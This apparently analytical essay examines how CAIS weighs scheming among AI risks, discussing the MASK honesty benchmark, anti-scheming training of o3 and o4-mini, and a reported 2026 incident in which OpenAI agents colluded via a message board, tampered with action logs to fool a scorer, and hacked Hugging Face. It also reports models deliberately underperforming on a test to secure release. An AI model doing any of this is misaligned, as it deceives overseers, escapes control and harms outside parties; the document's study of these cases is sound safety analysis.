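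Hendrycks was blunter in a November 2023 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks*. He attributed the focus on rogue AI largely to the cultural influence of people who entered the field early, and said they had mistakenly treated malicious use as a distraction. One of his main reasons for writing the paper was that in 2022 nobody seemed to be talking about AI and biological weapons. He also said a third world war wouldn't directly cause extinction by AI but would make it more likely, because armies would rush to give AIs control of weapons.

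This explains why a community might have neglected other risks, but it isn't evidence that rogue AI is less dangerous than its members thought. Hendrycks's better argument is practical. Early researchers stuck to narrow technical work because they thought a small group had no hope of changing institutions. By 2023 governments and the public were paying attention, and he thought they had some time to act.

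### Which problem to solve first

Writers who put scheming first don't seem to have answered the paper directly, but one could draw an objection from Carlsmith's arguments. The objection is that listing causes doesn't establish which to solve first, and that a scheming AI differs from the other hazards because it can work against the safeguards meant to contain it. Some of what Hendrycks and colleagues write supports this objection. They call power-seeking AIs "uniquely adversarial" and observe that an oil spill doesn't resist the people cleaning it up. They also admit that liability for cloud companies would achieve little if rogue AIs could easily evade the companies' monitoring.

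The objection applies particularly to the Swiss cheese approach. Suppose three safeguards each miss one problem in ten. If their failures are independent, only one problem in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they all miss the same problems, one in ten does. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the general point that layers of defence protect well only if they don't share weaknesses. A schemer that understood all three safeguards could look for a weakness they share.

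A scheming AI is not the only threat that could do this. Terrorists and hackers look for weaknesses too, and Hendrycks and colleagues want systems for detecting misuse to be built with that in mind. Safeguards can also fail together without an adversary. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* gives collusion between AIs as one possible shared weakness, but another is a developer's unwillingness to pay the extra cost of safety, which a race would encourage. A schemer's real advantage is that it may already be doing the safety research or running the monitoring, whereas a terrorist would first have to break in.

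The paper also contains material for a reply, though its authors don't present it as one. Competition and careless management affect whether anyone builds a deceptive AI and whether anyone trusts it. In another of the paper's stories, a company's chief risk officer warns that its safeguards against hackers won't be good enough for its next model. The other executives overrule the warning, and a hacker uses that model to attack a bank. They overrule a second warning as well, and the officer resigns, barred by contract from criticising the company. Terrorists then use the following model to steal nuclear and biological secrets. Executives could also overrule a warning about scheming, in which case even a perfect test for it would be useless.

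That is a good reason not to work on scheming alone, but it doesn't show that governance can replace the technical work. The company in "Treacherous Turn" was careful by ordinary standards and still released a schemer, because it had no test that could detect scheming. Slowing the race would have given the company more time, but that would have helped only if someone had used it to develop such a test.

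In the interview, Hendrycks criticised the older demand for an airtight solution that works the first time. He thought people could correct some errors as they went along, though they couldn't safely make many. That is reasonable for proxy gaming like the boat's, which anyone watching can see. A capable schemer would hide its errors until correcting them was much harder. But if weaker models scheme first and do it badly, developers could catch some of them and learn from those failures too.

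## 2024 to 2026: how CAIS weighed scheming as the evidence grew

In 2024, researchers began to look for early, clumsy scheming in real models. CAIS did related work on whether models lie, but continued to treat scheming as one danger among several.

Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), opens with the four sources of risk. Deceptive alignment appears later, in a chapter on the safety of single AI systems. Other chapters cover safety engineering, governance and collective action problems, where the argument from natural selection appears again. This arrangement fits Hendrycks's view that making each AI safe wouldn't be enough, and it gives scheming no special priority.

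### Honesty under pressure

Many tests of truthfulness ask a model factual questions and mark the answers right or wrong. A model can fail because it doesn't know the answer or because it lies, and the score doesn't show which. Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues (2025), working at CAIS and the data company Scale AI, separated lying from not knowing in *The MASK Benchmark*.

The researchers first ask a model a question in neutral terms to establish what it believes. Then they ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. A test might cast the model as a publicist for a company accused of fraud and have a customer ask whether the accusation is true. If the model contradicts its earlier answer, that counts as a lie, even if the earlier answer was wrong. They measure accuracy separately, by comparing the model's belief with the facts.

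They wrote more than 1,500 such cases and tested 30 models on them. No model was honest in more than 46% of cases, though the rest were not all lies, since models could also dodge the question. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, which is evidence against the idea that honesty comes with general ability. Simple interventions helped but didn't solve the problem.

MASK measures deception in the broad sense. The publicist lies because the job seems to call for it, and need not have a hidden aim of its own. The method would also miss a careful schemer, because it takes the model's answer to the neutral question as its real belief. A model that told the same lie both times would be counted as honest but misinformed.

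### Loss of control as a security problem

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI. They describe three threats to national security: rival states, terrorists and loss of control. They don't formally rank the three, but in the abstract they warn of war between great powers and of terrorists using AI hackers and AI virologists, and don't mention loss of control.

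Loss of control plays a larger part in their main proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one country tried to build an AI far more capable than people, its rivals would fear that it might dominate them, or that it might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expect rivals to sabotage such a project, first with spying and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by bombing data centres. They hope the threat of sabotage will deter countries from trying. They also want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to strengthen their own economies and armies.

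Deterrence of this kind doesn't require anyone to know whether an AI is scheming. A rival that fears domination has a reason to attack even if the AI is perfectly obedient. That is an advantage while no reliable test for scheming exists, but it only delays the problem. A country that eventually went ahead, with or without its rivals' consent, would still have to decide whether to trust the AI it had built.

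### Training models not to scheme

Later in 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train scheming out of two models, o3 and o4-mini. Schoen, Nitishinskaya, Balesni and colleagues (2025) reported the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They couldn't observe scheming directly, so they counted covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, they compared a scheming model to a trader who breaks the rules and hides the evidence. Such a trader can look more law-abiding than an honest colleague with smaller profits.

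In one scenario, models came across a document suggesting that their developers wouldn't release them if they did too well on a chemistry test, and some gave wrong answers on purpose.

The researchers wrote a set of principles against covert action and trained the models to read and reason about them before acting. They then gave the models 26 kinds of test that differed from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini.

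However, the models' written reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested, and these became more frequent after the training. Covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning and rarer when they inserted them. So part of the improvement may have come from models recognising tests.

If a trained model recognised nine in ten tests as tests and always behaved well in those, an overall rate of 0.4% would mean a rate of 4% in the tests it mistook for real situations. That would still be a large improvement on 13%, but it would be ten times the published figure. The nine-in-ten share is invented, and nobody knows the true one.

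The study illustrates Carlsmith's worry about removing scheming after detecting it, since the developers still don't know how much of the bad behaviour remains outside their tests. But it doesn't show that o3 was scheming in his strict sense, because a covert action can serve a goal that lasts only as long as the task.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give the fullest independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them work at the evaluation group METR, and the third works at Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI. They spent six days at OpenAI and used AI to help analyse about 1,300 records of what agents did and thought.

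OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills. It told each agent to break into a program by exploiting one particular weakness, and meant to keep the agents apart. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, came across one another and set up a message board. About 1,200 agents used it between July 8 and July 13, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

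The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had cheated, so hundreds of them worked on ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90% of those active on the board once it was under way. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds.

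CAIS had described the motive differently in two newsletters earlier in August, before the investigation came out, writing that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers. An agent looking for an answer has a reason to stop when it finds one. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told reporters that the agents kept coordinating even after they had the answers, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

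### Whether it was scheming

Scheming in the strict sense would require the agents to have behaved well in training in order to gain power later. Most of the evidence suggests they simply wanted passing scores on the tests in front of them and were impatient to get them. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*, an August 18 newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents had been leaving each other messages in test environments since May. They were discovered on July 4, when their changes to one of OpenAI's systems caused an outage. A schemer waiting for its chance would have tried to avoid exposing itself this way.

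Some agents, however, risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, and others recruited volunteers for these experiments, sometimes applying heavy pressure. An agent that cared only about its own score would have no obvious reason to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues found that agents were generally inclined to help their "peers", and one researcher told them that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases. Carlsmith's definition covers an AI that seeks power for other AIs, but these agents seem to have been helping one another pass a test. The investigators did not study how the behaviour arose in training, so they can't rule out a longer-term aim.

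The evidence for scheming in the loose sense is much stronger. At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. This would presumably have counted as covert action in the 2025 study.

Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, defines scheming slightly more narrowly. According to his *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), a model schemes when it knowingly deceives humans to pursue its own goals while hiding its abilities and intentions. In the tampering cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. The motive is different, but OpenAI's staff would have had to rely on the same altered records either way.

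Hobbhahn wrote his article on September 30, the day he testified to a Senate subcommittee about rogue AI. He compares a scheming model to a disloyal employee who appears to help while secretly working against his employer. He also argues that AI's abilities are growing faster than the methods for aligning it. When asked to speed up the code for training a small model, Anthropic's Claude made it run three times as fast in May 2025 and 52 times as fast in April 2026. He says Claude now leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February.

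These figures support the argument for dealing with scheming first, though they don't show that it is common. As companies hand more research to AIs, they stand to lose more if the AIs are dishonest.

The Hugging Face investigators faced this problem too. Many of the records were millions of words or word-fragments long, so they had AI agents do most of the reading. The model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying in its analysis, but they weren't confident they would have noticed.

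### Which of the four sources it shows

In the taxonomy of Hendrycks and his coauthors, the attack belongs primarily under rogue AIs. It began as proxy gaming, when agents pursued a passing score by means their instructions forbade. Gaining access to more and more systems was a step towards the score, which is how power-seeking is supposed to arise. The agents became deceptive when they tried to make their cheating look legitimate.

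But how OpenAI ran the test also mattered. The company gave agents impossible tasks by mistake, and its safeguards against hacking were off for the test. After the July 4 outage, it withdrew the agents' access, repaired the system and went on training. Days later the agents had built another message board. According to the Center for AI Safety's August 4 newsletter, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the models were then loose on the internet for several days before the company realized it. This is the kind of organizational failure that Hendrycks and his coauthors warned about in 2023, and a better-run company might have prevented the attack without knowing anything about its models' aims.

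Nobody was using the agents maliciously. Michael Dalton of OpenAI warned, however, that attackers would soon use groups of agents on purpose.

The investigators' findings also support Hendrycks's complaint that safety researchers think too much about single systems. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson argues that individually safe agents often don't form a safe group. Some of OpenAI's agents might have passed a test for scheming when tested alone, then joined the attack after reading the message board.

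Some critics object to the word "rogue". Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but hides important issues. He still takes the incidents seriously, and he finds it worrying that OpenAI agents impersonated the administrator of a German-language wiki in another case. His objection is fair to the extent that "rogue" suggests a machine rebelling against its makers. These agents were trying to pass a test their makers had set, and the word can draw attention away from the company that set it.

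The CAIS definition doesn't require rebellion, though. The agents were pursuing a goal against human interests when they broke into another company's computers. But they were beyond human control only until OpenAI knew what they were doing and could shut them down.

### What CAIS stressed in late 2026

In its August 4 newsletter, the Center for AI Safety treated the attack as a sign of misalignment and compared it with earlier cases of AIs cheating at tasks. It warned that future models could cause a catastrophe if they pursue goals with determination but don't fully share human interests. It also argued that securing computers well enough to contain highly capable models would probably take years, so more of them may escape unless companies deliberately slow AI development. Since no company or country wants to slow down alone, they would need an agreement and a way to check that everyone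 kept it.

Neither that newsletter nor the August 18 one uses the word "scheming", although the second has "covert cooperation" in its title and reports that some agents knew they were exceeding the test's limits. Given what the investigators later found, "misalignment" was probably the safer word. Still, a reader worried about scheming would want to know whether the next models will cheat less or only hide it better, and slowing down doesn't settle that by itself.

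CAIS did report on that concern. In September, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered fears that OpenAI's new model, GPT-6 Astra, would be harder to monitor for misaligned behaviour. Two weeks later, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered a new benchmark of how often models cheat.

The same incident could support different priorities, as the Senate hearing at which Hobbhahn spoke shows. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now leads the AI Futures Project, stressed the race between AI companies. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) told the senators that OpenAI and Anthropic were competing to automate AI research, and put the chance that they would succeed by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He expected groups of agents hundreds of times larger than the one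 that attacked Hugging Face, with humans relying on AIs to explain what was going on. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making companies pay for damage their systems cause.

Hendrycks's writing that autumn was closer to Kokotajlo's and Hawley's concerns than to Hobbhahn's. On September 9 he published *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026), an essay about utilitarianism, the view that people should bring about as much well-being as possible. According to its summary, utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. The danger comes from what these developers want. A test for scheming would not protect against it, since an AI could be completely honest and still help them carry out their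 plans.

In November CAIS turned its attention to Anthropic. On the 18th, the day before the company first sold shares to the public, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accused it of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reported that CAIS also accused Anthropic of dropping its commitments to pause development unilaterally.

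In its press release *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS described itself as having joined a coalition, but Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that CAIS had led the effort. By then more than 1,000 people had signed. Hendrycks's profile lists him as an adviser to xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, which is relevant to weighing his criticism but doesn't make the charges false.

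The statement is about company conduct and the race. It mentions loss of control only as something Anthropic itself warns of, and it doesn't mention scheming. It singles out Anthropic, although OpenAI's agents had carried out the July attack, on the view that Anthropic is the only rival that presents itself as a safety company.

That emphasis may have helped attract such a mixed group, since people could sign without agreeing on whether AIs are likely to scheme. The signatories include Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about misaligned AI, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Constantin quotes Hendrycks as saying that the signatories disagree about nearly everything, but all fear a company that has come to equate its own power with the good of humanity.
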